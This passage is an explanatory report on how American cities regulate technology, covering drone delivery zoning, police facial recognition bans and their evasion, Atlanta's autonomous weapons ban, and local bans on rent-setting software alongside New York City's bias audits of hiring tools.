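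In September the council of Belvedere, a small town on San Francisco Bay, voted 3–2 to advance an ordinance that keeps delivery hubs away from homes and limits where drones can land (Callister, 2026, *Belvedere approves Marin’s first commercial drone delivery rules*). A month later, residents of Westborough, Massachusetts, overwhelmingly approved a bylaw to restrict Amazon's drone deliveries (CBS News, *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries*).

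Portland, Oregon, is considering a moratorium on building drone delivery bases while the city writes rules. Amazon had applied to build one at its warehouse in the north of the city, and neighbors objected, citing the experience of Texas towns. On October 14, eleven of the twelve councilors voted to consider the moratorium, and the twelfth was absent. State law then required the council to wait at least 45 days before adopting it. Amazon canceled its first permit meeting with the city the day before the vote, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026). As of early December, the council had not held the final vote.

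Zoning suits these towns because it applies before the noise starts and does not mention flight. But a town cannot zone land outside its borders. The MK30 can fly 7.5 miles from its base, so a single base can serve an area larger than Portland, and a warehouse in a neighboring suburb could send drones over the city without a city permit. For a town as small as Belvedere, almost any base would be in another jurisdiction.

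Belvedere's limit on landings partly addresses this, and the FAA accepts that cities may choose landing places. But some delivery drones do not land at the customer's house. Drones from Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, hover and lower packages on a line, so a landing rule has to be worded carefully to cover them. If a town wrote the rule broadly enough to stop all deliveries, a company could argue that the rule regulates an air carrier's services.

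A city may take more legal risk by setting conditions on a drone base than by deciding where it goes. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Burbank, California, that stopped jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., because federal control of aircraft noise preempted it. A zoning permit that closed a drone base overnight would look rather similar. The city could reply that it is limiting the use of a warehouse, as it might with late-night truck deliveries. It is hard to predict which view a court would take, and the answer matters because neighbors usually want limits on hours and on the number of flights.

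Some councils are still interested in the approach that failed in Newton. Wheat Ridge, Colorado, discussed a ban on drones over most public spaces in August 2026, and TechSpot's *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city* noted that the FAA might be an obstacle. A ban limited to the air just above parks would have a better chance.

### Part 108

Drone operators currently need special permission from the FAA to fly a drone out of their sight, a requirement that limits delivery companies. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules, called Part 108, that would make such flights routine. They would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their cargo and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

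The FAA missed the December 7, 2026 deadline that Congress had set for the final Part 108 rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had had the text since July 10 and still had not released it on December 8. The most contested part of the proposal would require some manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. Private pilots objected, and in January the FAA reopened public comments on this provision.

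The proposal does not appear to change how power is divided between federal and local governments. Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* quotes an analysis by the law firm Kaplan Kirsch, which concluded that the FAA would keep control of safety and airspace while states and cities would keep control of land use planning and zoning. Drones would have to broadcast their identity and location, which would help police find out who is flying, but police would have only limited authority to act against a drone that broke the rules. The final text could differ. Laura Kilgarriff, a lawyer at the firm, told Kaye that more flights may lead more cities to pass ordinances and test what they can control.

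Part 108 could also make those ordinances more important to residents. The people of College Station could take their objections to the FAA because Amazon needed federal approval to expand at that site. FLYING expects the new rule to spare companies from seeking permission again for each new location. If it does, the local zoning hearing may be the main place where neighbors can object to a base, and a town whose zoning code doesn't mention drone bases might not hold a hearing.

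## Cities restricting their own police: facial recognition

A city can restrict the technology its own police use much more easily than it can tell a company where to fly drones, because it is acting as an employer and a customer. Such a rule takes away no company's permit, no federal agency licenses police searches, and nobody has a right to sell software to a police department. A court struck down Newton's drone rules and Texas cancelled Austin's fingerprint checks, but when bans on police facial recognition have ended, it has usually been because lawmakers changed their minds.

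Facial recognition software measures a face in a picture and compares the measurements with a database, usually of mug shots, driver's license photos or pictures from social media. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still image of an unknown suspect and gets back a list of similar faces. Live facial recognition continuously compares faces in video from street cameras with a watch list and alerts officers when someone on the list walks past.

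People object to both because they fear mistakes and constant monitoring, which stretches the idea of a nuisance. Complaints are also less likely to alert a city to violations, because people whose faces the police have searched usually never find out.

### San Francisco's ordinance

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, making it the first American city to do so, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019). They passed an amended version in June, and Mayor London Breed let it become law without signing it. The ban is one short clause in a long ordinance about surveillance equipment. The table summarizes the June text, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019).

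| Clause | What it says |
|---|---|
| Ban | No department may obtain, keep, access or use face recognition, or any information that comes from it |
| Accidental receipt | A department does not break the ban if it receives a result it never asked for and logs it |
| Other tools | A department needs the board's approval before it seeks money for, acquires, borrows or finds a new use for surveillance technology, such as license plate readers or gunshot detectors |
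| Test for approval | The benefits must outweigh the costs, and the use must not fall more heavily on any community |
| Emergencies | A department may use an unapproved tool when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, but must stop within seven days |
| District attorney and sheriff | Either can step outside the rules by certifying in writing that an investigation or prosecution needs the tool |
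| Airport and port | The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities |
| Enforcement | Anyone may sue the city after giving it 30 days to correct the violation, and a winner recovers legal fees |

The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the emergency clause probably does not cover face searches. The exception for the district attorney and sheriff reflects the limits of a city's power as an employer, because both are elected officials with duties under state law.

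The supervisors wrote that facial recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that the technology would worsen racial injustice. The ban had little effect on the police at the time, since they had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Daniel Castro, vice president of a technology policy foundation, told the newspaper that the city would be stuck with outdated technology.

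San Francisco soon had to amend its ordinance because it covered any process that helps identify or verify a person by their face, including the feature that unlocks many phones. In December 2019 the Board of Supervisors allowed departments to own devices with such a feature, provided that the manufacturer had built it in, nobody could delete it and nobody used it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argues that "artificial intelligence" is too vague and broad a term to define what a law covers, and that lawmakers should name specific applications, such as facial recognition. San Francisco's ordinance did name facial recognition, but its definition still covered devices the city had not meant to ban.

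The same amendment barred court remedies for violations that the city corrected in time after receiving notice. This works for a camera that a department can switch off, but it is less clear how a city can correct a search that an officer has already run.

The current San Francisco Administrative Code is also narrower than the June 2019 text. It bans face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" and results that come from it. Read literally, this might let an officer use a match that another agency produced on its own system, though the police department has not publicly taken that position.

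### Approving tools one at a time

The approval process is older than the ban. Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco, adopted one in 2016, and Berkeley followed in 2018. San Francisco modeled its ordinance on Berkeley's, according to Berkeley's 2019 proposal to add a face recognition ban to its own rules, *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*.

An approval requirement suits tools that a council might want to keep, but it restricts the police only if the council is willing to refuse them. San Diego signed contracts for more than 3,000 smart streetlights and license plate readers in 2016 and did not tell the public for three years. In 2022 it passed an ordinance requiring public approval and an impact report for each surveillance technology, and created a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board. The council later granted a police request to switch 500 of the streetlights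 back on, and in 2025 it renewed the funding against the board's advice. Khalid Alexander, who had campaigned for the ordinance, resigned from the board, writing that the mayor and most of the council were unwilling or unable to consider refusing the police.

In *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, 2026), police captain Charles Lara makes the opposite complaint, that the ordinance delays new technology by many months and stops the department from sharing its data with other jurisdictions. The process is slow and public, but the police have so far got the streetlights they wanted, so both complaints can be true.

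In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the approval process for most police surveillance tools. Under Proposition E, the police may use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, and may keep using it unless the supervisors vote against it. The measure left the face recognition ban in place. That December, the supervisors changed surveillance reports from annual to every two years, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024). They also required departments to describe each violation with its date and place, and to record complaints about receiving face recognition results.

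### How far the bans spread

Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a facial recognition ban in June 2019, Oakland in July and Berkeley in October. MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* quotes Ben Ewen-Campen, who sponsored Somerville's ordinance. He compared the technology to a law requiring everyone in public to wear a barcode linked to a database they could not ask about.

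Many more cities passed bans after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in May 2020. Boston and Austin did so that June, Austin in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. Jackson, Mississippi, and Portland, Maine, soon followed, and both councils gave unequal treatment as a reason.

By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition, according to a count by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, cited in MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post investigation. In another count by the association, which the newspaper cited a year later, four states (Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia) and at least 19 cities in nine other states barred live identification or tracking. The two counts measure different things, so they do not show a decline. The best estimate is roughly 20 local bans, in a country with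 about 18,000 police agencies.

Cities were the first to ban all use of facial recognition by their police. Before San Francisco acted, though, Oregon and New Hampshire had barred police from using it on body-camera video.

### Portland, Oregon, and private businesses

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, passing one ordinance for city bureaus and another for private businesses. From January 2021, a business could not use face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The business ordinance has exceptions for people unlocking their own devices, for face detection in social media apps and for uses that other laws require.

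The second ordinance lacks the legal advantage of the first because it restricts what companies may do on their own premises. It rests on the police power, so the state could preempt it like any other business rule. Portland left enforcement largely to the people a business scans. They can sue for $1,000 a day in damages, according to a compliance summary by Sparkco, a software vendor. That amount is large enough to worry a shop with many customers, but customers have to discover the scan before they can sue.

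In 2021 Baltimore banned the use of facial recognition by businesses, residents and city agencies. The ban could not cover the Baltimore Police Department, which was legally a state agency outside the council's control. The ordinance expired at the end of 2022.

### Asking the police next door

A city's ban on facial recognition applies only to its own police, so a neighboring town can still run searches. In 2020, Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess told colleagues that their ban was "simply for window dressing" because the city's police worked closely with state agencies that had the software.

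The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that police in two Massachusetts cities said openly that they could use facial recognition results obtained by others. Northampton's chief said the department could use results from outside agencies and from businesses. Easthampton's police accepted them from other agencies but not from businesses. An aide to the councillor who wrote Boston's ban confirmed that Boston police might get access the same way.

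San Francisco and Austin banned their police from using information from face recognition as well as the software, to stop officers from having other agencies run searches for them. MacMillan found that officers in both cities asked other agencies to run searches anyway.

| | San Francisco | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the Post found | At least 5 | At least 13 |
| Who ran them | A regional intelligence center and Daly City police | Police in Leander, a suburb |
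| Result | No matches | Apparent matches in some cases |
| Department's reply | The requests broke the ordinance and it had not authorized them | It had not authorized the searches and would review them for violations |

Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander police for facial recognition searches at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. Leander used Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images from social media, and one officer there ran most of the searches. One Austin detective wrote to that officer on the recommendation of Austin's robbery unit, which suggests that officers in the department were telling each other about the service, rather than one detective acting alone. A search identified Tyrell Johnson, who is accused of robbing a 7-Eleven and says he is innocent. Prosecutors cite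 a matching hand tattoo and clothing.

The surveillance ordinance's reporting requirement led San Francisco's police to admit their five searches, but the city imposed no penalty. The department said its internal investigators had examined all five incidents but would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, believes there were more such searches. He told the Post that officers sent out "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' pictures, knowing that other agencies might run them through their own facial recognition software. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The dispute is hard to settle because the ordinance lets a department receive results it did not request, and a flier does not specifically request a facial recognition search.

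Other records would not reveal most evasions either. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in police reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it, since police treat a match as a lead and not as evidence. The 18 known searches are therefore a minimum. But 18 is very few for two large cities over several years, and if the real number is close to that, the bans greatly reduced the use of the technology without ending it.

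### New Orleans and Virginia change their minds

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council voted 4–2 to allow it under conditions. Police could search only for specific suspects in violent crimes and had to report each search to the council. They had to send a still image to a state intelligence center, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match.

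Police did not follow the conditions. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), officers began receiving live alerts in early 2023 from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former officer Bryan Lagarde. More than 200 of the group's cameras compared passers-by with a watch list and sent the names and locations of matches to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA said the cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The Post confirmed that police had charged at least four people only with nonviolent crimes. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

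Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 after a captain raised them in a review. The Post had begun asking for records two months earlier. A department spokesman said the department did not own, rely on or condone Project NOLA's systems. Project NOLA's staff still called, texted and emailed police to tell them where to find wanted people.

District attorney Jason Williams argued that the police had broken no rule, because a call from Lagarde is no different from a call by a neighbor who sees a crime from the window. The comparison would be fair if the group had only passed on what it happened to see, but in one case it helped the police identify and find a suspect, which neighbors don't usually do. A detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of the suspect and asked for help. Lagarde's software suggested a name, the detective got a warrant,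 and Lagarde put the suspect on the watch list. A few days later a camera recognized the suspect and alerted the police.

Officers had a practical reason to prefer the cameras, because the official process had led to only one arrest since October 2022 and investigators complained that it was slow. Kirkpatrick and Williams wanted the council to change the rules, and Kirkpatrick favored a live, city-run system that would be banned from use at protests. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the council was considering a proposal to authorize Project NOLA's system.

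Virginia reversed itself even faster. A 2021 state law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. In 2022 the legislature replaced that law with a list of permitted uses, which includes identifying a crime suspect but not live tracking. The software must also score at least 98 percent for "true positives" in federal tests. That score measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, but a wrongful arrest usually begins when the culprit is not in the database and the software returns the closest lookalike.

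### Wrongful arrests and solved crimes

A retrospective search nearly always returns possible matches. An officer then picks one and may show that person's photo to a witness, who is likely to find it familiar because the software chose it for its resemblance to the culprit. The witness appears to confirm the match independently but is partly repeating the software's mistake. Detroit, where police in 2020 made the first known wrongful arrest of this kind, addressed the problem without a ban by agreeing in a 2024 legal settlement not to arrest people based only on a match, or on a lineup that follows directly from one.

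The Post knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in May 2024, six of them of Black people, and at least eight a year later. That is few compared with the many thousands of searches that American police run, but the known cases come mainly from people who learned about the search and sued, so the true number is almost certainly higher. Nobody can calculate an error rate per search, because police don't publish how many searches lead to an arrest.

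Laboratory tests are better evidence of whether error rates differ by race. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office released tests of the software that police there used to search their national database. With the match threshold set low, searches wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The Home Office said it had bought a newer algorithm that showed no significant bias.

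The police can therefore make the gap much smaller through the algorithm they buy and the settings they use, which weakens one of the two arguments for a ban. The other argument, that the government should not be able to follow everyone through the streets, gets stronger as the software improves, because a more accurate system is better at following people. A council that bans facial recognition only because it makes mistakes should expect to revisit the decision.

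Supporters say the technology solves crimes, and in New Orleans they credited Project NOLA's cameras with a sharp fall in crime, according to The Marshall Project (2025), though violent crime was falling in much of the country at the same time. Johnson and colleagues offer better evidence in a 2024 article in *Cities*. Using data on 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, they compared changes in crime in cities that adopted facial recognition with changes in those that had not yet done so. Adoption was followed by lower rates of serious violence and homicide, and they found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

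This design controls for fixed differences between cities and trends common to all of them, but not for other changes a city made at the same time. Police forces that buy face recognition often also buy cameras and license plate readers and hire analysts, so the estimate may reflect a general investment in investigation. It also averages across cities with very different software and rules. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared more than a thousand cities at one point in time and found wider racial gaps in arrests where police used the technology. The newer study has the stronger design, but neither can show how much crime a ban causes or prevents, because so few cities have one.

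### The European Union's rule on live identification

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in a set list of serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing this. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

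San Francisco's ban is stricter because it also covers searches of still images, which the Act permits under the duties for high-risk systems. But the Act closes the loophole that defeated several American bans. Its rule on live identification binds the police in every EU country except Denmark and, in part, Ireland, which have opt-outs under the EU treaties, so officers elsewhere in the EU can't avoid it by asking the next town for a live search. The Act also covers work that others do for the police, so an arrangement like Project NOLA's would be hard to defend. It forbids building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did to build the one that Leander searched on Austin's behalf. However, the Act doesn't apply to national security work, and a country that wants live identification can write a broad law within the exceptions.

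### Atlanta and armed robots

In October 2026 Atlanta used the same power to ban autonomous weapons, which its police did not have. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari proposed the H.A.L.T. Act (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) after U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a military command for autonomous warfare. *‘Robots with guns’* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that Bakhtiari expected such weapons to reach local police. Ritchie reported that the council approved the ban on October 19, two weeks after Bakhtiari introduced it.

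The act stops the city from buying or accepting autonomous weapons and weaponized AI systems, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). The ban on accepting them matters because American police forces get much of their military equipment free from the federal government. Bakhtiari said the act would also cover drones that fire Tasers, which an executive at Axon, the maker of Tasers, had discussed as a future product.

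The ban's scope will depend on whether it includes weapons that a person controls. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives. An officer operated the robot, so a ban limited to machines that kill without human oversight would not have applied. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

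Atlanta's ban has the same gap as the face recognition bans, because a state or county force could still bring an armed robot into the city, though that would be much harder to hide than an emailed photograph.

On December 7 the Atlanta council voted 14–0 for new oversight of cameras, drones and license plate readers that the police already use. *Atlanta approves three-tier review for police facial recognition* (DiRienzo, 2026) describes the review process included in the measure. Several members said they would still like to do more, according to *City of Atlanta passes surveillance regulation* (Abusaid, 2026). San Francisco had likewise banned facial recognition when its police were no longer testing it. Councils in New Orleans and San Diego found it much harder to take away a tool that police had come to rely on.

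## City rules for software: rent-setting and hiring algorithms

Rent-setting and hiring software is harder for residents to notice than a drone or a scooter. A tenant cannot tell from a renewal letter whether software set the rent, and a job applicant rarely knows that a program ranked the applications. As with police face searches, few people are in a position to complain. Cities have still regulated both kinds of software, using the police power because the users are private businesses. More than a dozen local governments have banned landlords from using one type of rent-setting software. New York City has a milder rule for hiring software, which employers may use if an outside auditor has checked it for bias and the results are public.

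### How software sets a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. Landlords supply data that they would not normally show a competitor, such as the rents tenants actually pay, which apartments are empty and when leases end. The software pools data from many landlords to make its recommendations.

In a hypothetical example, a landlord owns 100 apartments and rents 95 of them at $2,000 a month, for $190,000. If this landlord alone raises the rent to $2,100, some tenants move to cheaper buildings nearby, occupancy falls to 88, and income drops to $184,800. If the neighboring landlords raise their rents too, tenants have fewer places to go, occupancy falls only to 93, and income rises to $195,300. Each landlord would prefer this outcome, but whoever raises rents first risks losing income. A program that pools their lease data and advises all of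 them could help them raise rents together without meeting.

The main dispute in court was whether RealPage's software worked this way. The U.S. Justice Department, which sued in August 2024, cited an executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" rather than in competing in a way that held the industry down, according to Newsday. RealPage says that landlords can reject its recommendations and that the software also lowers rents when apartments stand empty. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost to renters at $3.8 billion in 2023, and Nagaram uses the same figure in *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*. This modeled estimate depends heavily on how much of the rent increase the model attributes to coordination.

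Journalism and lawsuits brought rent-setting software to the attention of city councils. ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage in October 2022, and tenants soon sued the company and about 50 large landlords under federal antitrust law. The attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and Arizona also sued before any city passed a ban.

Antitrust cases are slow, and plaintiffs usually have to prove an agreement or harm to competition. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same vendor. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* explains that the software's recommendations were not binding. However, the guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another. A city can avoid these difficulties by banning the software.

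### San Francisco and the cities that followed

San Francisco passed the first such ban in 2024, and it took effect that October. Landlords may not use software that draws on competitors' nonpublic data to advise them on rents or occupancy. Software that relies on public listings remains legal, which makes this a use-specific ban. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 local bans, including these:

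| Place | In force from | Penalty or damages | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Up to $1,000 per violation | Tenants |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | $2,000 per violation or three times the tenant's loss | Tenants and the city |
| Providence, Rhode Island | May 2025 | Up to $500 a day per violation | The city |
| Jersey City, New Jersey | June 2025 | Up to $2,000 a day | Tenants and the city |
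| Seattle | July 2025 | Up to $7,500 per violation | Tenants have sued |
| Berkeley, California | January 2026 | Up to $1,000 per violation | Tenants and the city |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 | Depends on the claim | Tenants |

San Diego, Hoboken, Spokane, Santa Ana, Portland (Oregon) and King County (Washington) also have bans, and one in Rockville, Maryland, starts in January 2027. San Francisco may count each apartment and each month as a separate violation, so a landlord who used the software for a year in a 200-apartment building could face 2,400 violations and $2.4 million in penalties.

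Berkeley's council gave two reasons for the ban in its ordinance: it did not want to wait years for the courts, and it wanted to put landlords who used the software on an equal footing with their competitors. It also wrote that the ordinance does not regulate how much rent a landlord may charge. Without that statement, a landlord could argue that state law preempts the ban, because many states forbid or restrict rent control.

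### Is a rent recommendation speech?

RealPage sued Berkeley on April 2, 2025, about two weeks after the council first voted for a ban. PYMNTS reported that RealPage accused the council of relying on false claims and giving it no chance to present facts. RealPage argued that a rent recommendation is speech, and that a law forbidding advice because of its subject must therefore pass the strictest First Amendment test. According to MLex's *RealPage not entitled to injunction of ban on using algorithms* (2025), Berkeley answered that it was regulating housing and economic activity and that any burden on speech was incidental.

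Both sides have a respectable case in the free-speech dispute over city bans on rent-setting software. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. Cities can reply that the First Amendment does not protect price fixing, even though companies do it with words. That argument is strongest when the government can prove an agreement to fix prices. The city bans punish use of the software without such proof, which makes them easier to enforce but more exposed to a free-speech challenge.

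Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley declined at an April hearing to block the ordinance immediately and asked for more information about the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025). Berkeley then agreed not to enforce the ordinance for the time being. The original text covered any process that used data to recommend prices in coordination with competitors. City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,992-N.S* (2025), which the council approved 8–0 that November, narrowed this to competitors' nonpublic data less than 90 days old. RealPage dropped the suit on January 14, 2026, and cannot bring the same claims again.

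The company never won a ruling, but it ended up with a much narrower ban. The new text also lets a developer train a model on competitors' recent data, as long as the data is not an input when the model calculates a recommendation. A developer that retrained its model every month could therefore build recent market information into it and arguably stay within the law.

Nagaram thought RealPage's suit had discouraged other governments from passing bans. It may have delayed a few, but eleven of the other bans on Morgan Lewis' list have taken effect since RealPage sued or will take effect later.

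### New York State and the federal settlement

New York became the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to the state's antitrust act on October 16, 2025. The law is broader than most of the city bans. It covers software that analyzes data from two or more landlords and recommends rents, even if the data is public. RealPage sued in November, before the law took effect on December 15.

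In September 2026 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, granted RealPage a preliminary injunction against part of New York's rent software law. She found the company "marginally" likely to win its free-speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state's attorney general asked her to reconsider, and as of late October RealPage was opposing that request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, and bans limited to confidential data are probably easier to defend, since a city can say they stop competitors from sharing secrets.

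The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. The company may keep selling its software, but it may not use competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents, and it may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. The training limit is stricter than Berkeley's ordinance. No court found the software illegal, and Pandya (2025), in *RealPage Settlement Shows DOJ Is Not Treating Algorithmic Pricing as Inherently Illegal*, points out that large parts of the business survived. The law firm Taft, writing for the industry in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords that they could carry on mostly as usual.

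A federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements in October 2026, ending the tenants' own antitrust case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Under the settlements, five attorneys general cannot seek damages for the same residents but can still pursue fines and court orders, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

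In July and August 2026, tenants began using the city bans to sue large landlords in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia. Providence has taken the operator of one apartment building to its municipal court. The defendants will have some good arguments. Vendors have changed their products, so a landlord may have subscribed to RealPage after a ban began without using the forbidden data. Morgan Lewis, which advises landlords, also expects challenges to the cities' authority and to the size of the penalties.

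A disclosure requirement is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a ban on advice. In October 2025 the federal court in Manhattan dismissed a retail association's suit against another New York law, which requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price (Orrick, *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law*, 2025). New York City had already chosen disclosure for hiring software.

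### New York City's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits screening job applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

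The main calculation in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. In an example from the city's rules, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

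Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers do not have to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool also selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79 against white men. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. After employers, software developers and advocacy groups commented on its drafts, the department let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. It also let employers with the same tool pool their data for an audit. Both choices are statistically sensible, but the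 first mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the published results.

The department's definition of a covered tool caused more trouble. The law applies to software that "substantially" assists a decision, which the rules limit to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and a recruiter's rating 45 percent appears to be outside the law, while a competitor that reverses the two numbers needs an audit of the same software.

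### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the audits that employers were supposed to post. They searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The students found no audit for about 95 percent of the employers, but these employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and some may have sent their notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. The sample also came from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said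 the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, since it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination suit.

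The city was not finding the missing audits either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a summary by an IT services company. Most of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

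The low number of complaints is not surprising, because the department asks people to name the tool and its type, which applicants can hardly do if nobody has told them about the software. The Comptroller found that the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI (100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

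### Why the rent bans are easier to enforce

A ban on rent-setting software applies to a product with a known seller and known buyers, so contracts, invoices and software settings can show whether a landlord used it and when. Whether Local Law 144 applies to a hiring tool depends on how much weight a hiring manager gave its score, and the employer may be the only one who knows.

Tenants can collect penalties from a landlord, so lawyers have a reason to look for violations, but Local Law 144 gives job applicants no right to sue over a missing audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for an employer that uses an unaudited tool all year at $547,500. For a large company, that may be less than the cost of losing one discrimination case.

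Even so, the rent bans did not by themselves reveal who used the software. The new tenant suits rely heavily on facts from the antitrust litigation, including landlords' admissions that they used it. Lawsuits may also reveal who uses hiring software. In 2025 a federal judge in California hearing an age-discrimination case ordered Workday, a large seller of hiring software, to provide a list of customers that had turned on certain AI features.

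New York City could ask sellers for such a list. Its current law requires nothing of them, and *Null Compliance* suggests that a city lacks power over software companies based elsewhere. Berkeley's ordinance is a counterexample, since it bars all sellers, wherever they are based, from selling the banned software to Berkeley landlords. A rule requiring sellers to report their New York customers and publish an audit of each tool would be less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a ban.

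Banning hiring software outright would be even simpler, but the case for it is weaker than the case for banning pooled rent data. The objection to pooled rent data is that it can help landlords stop competing even when the software works perfectly. A hiring tool may be more or less biased than the recruiter it assists, and a city that bans every tool would not find out which.

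## Local limits on data centers

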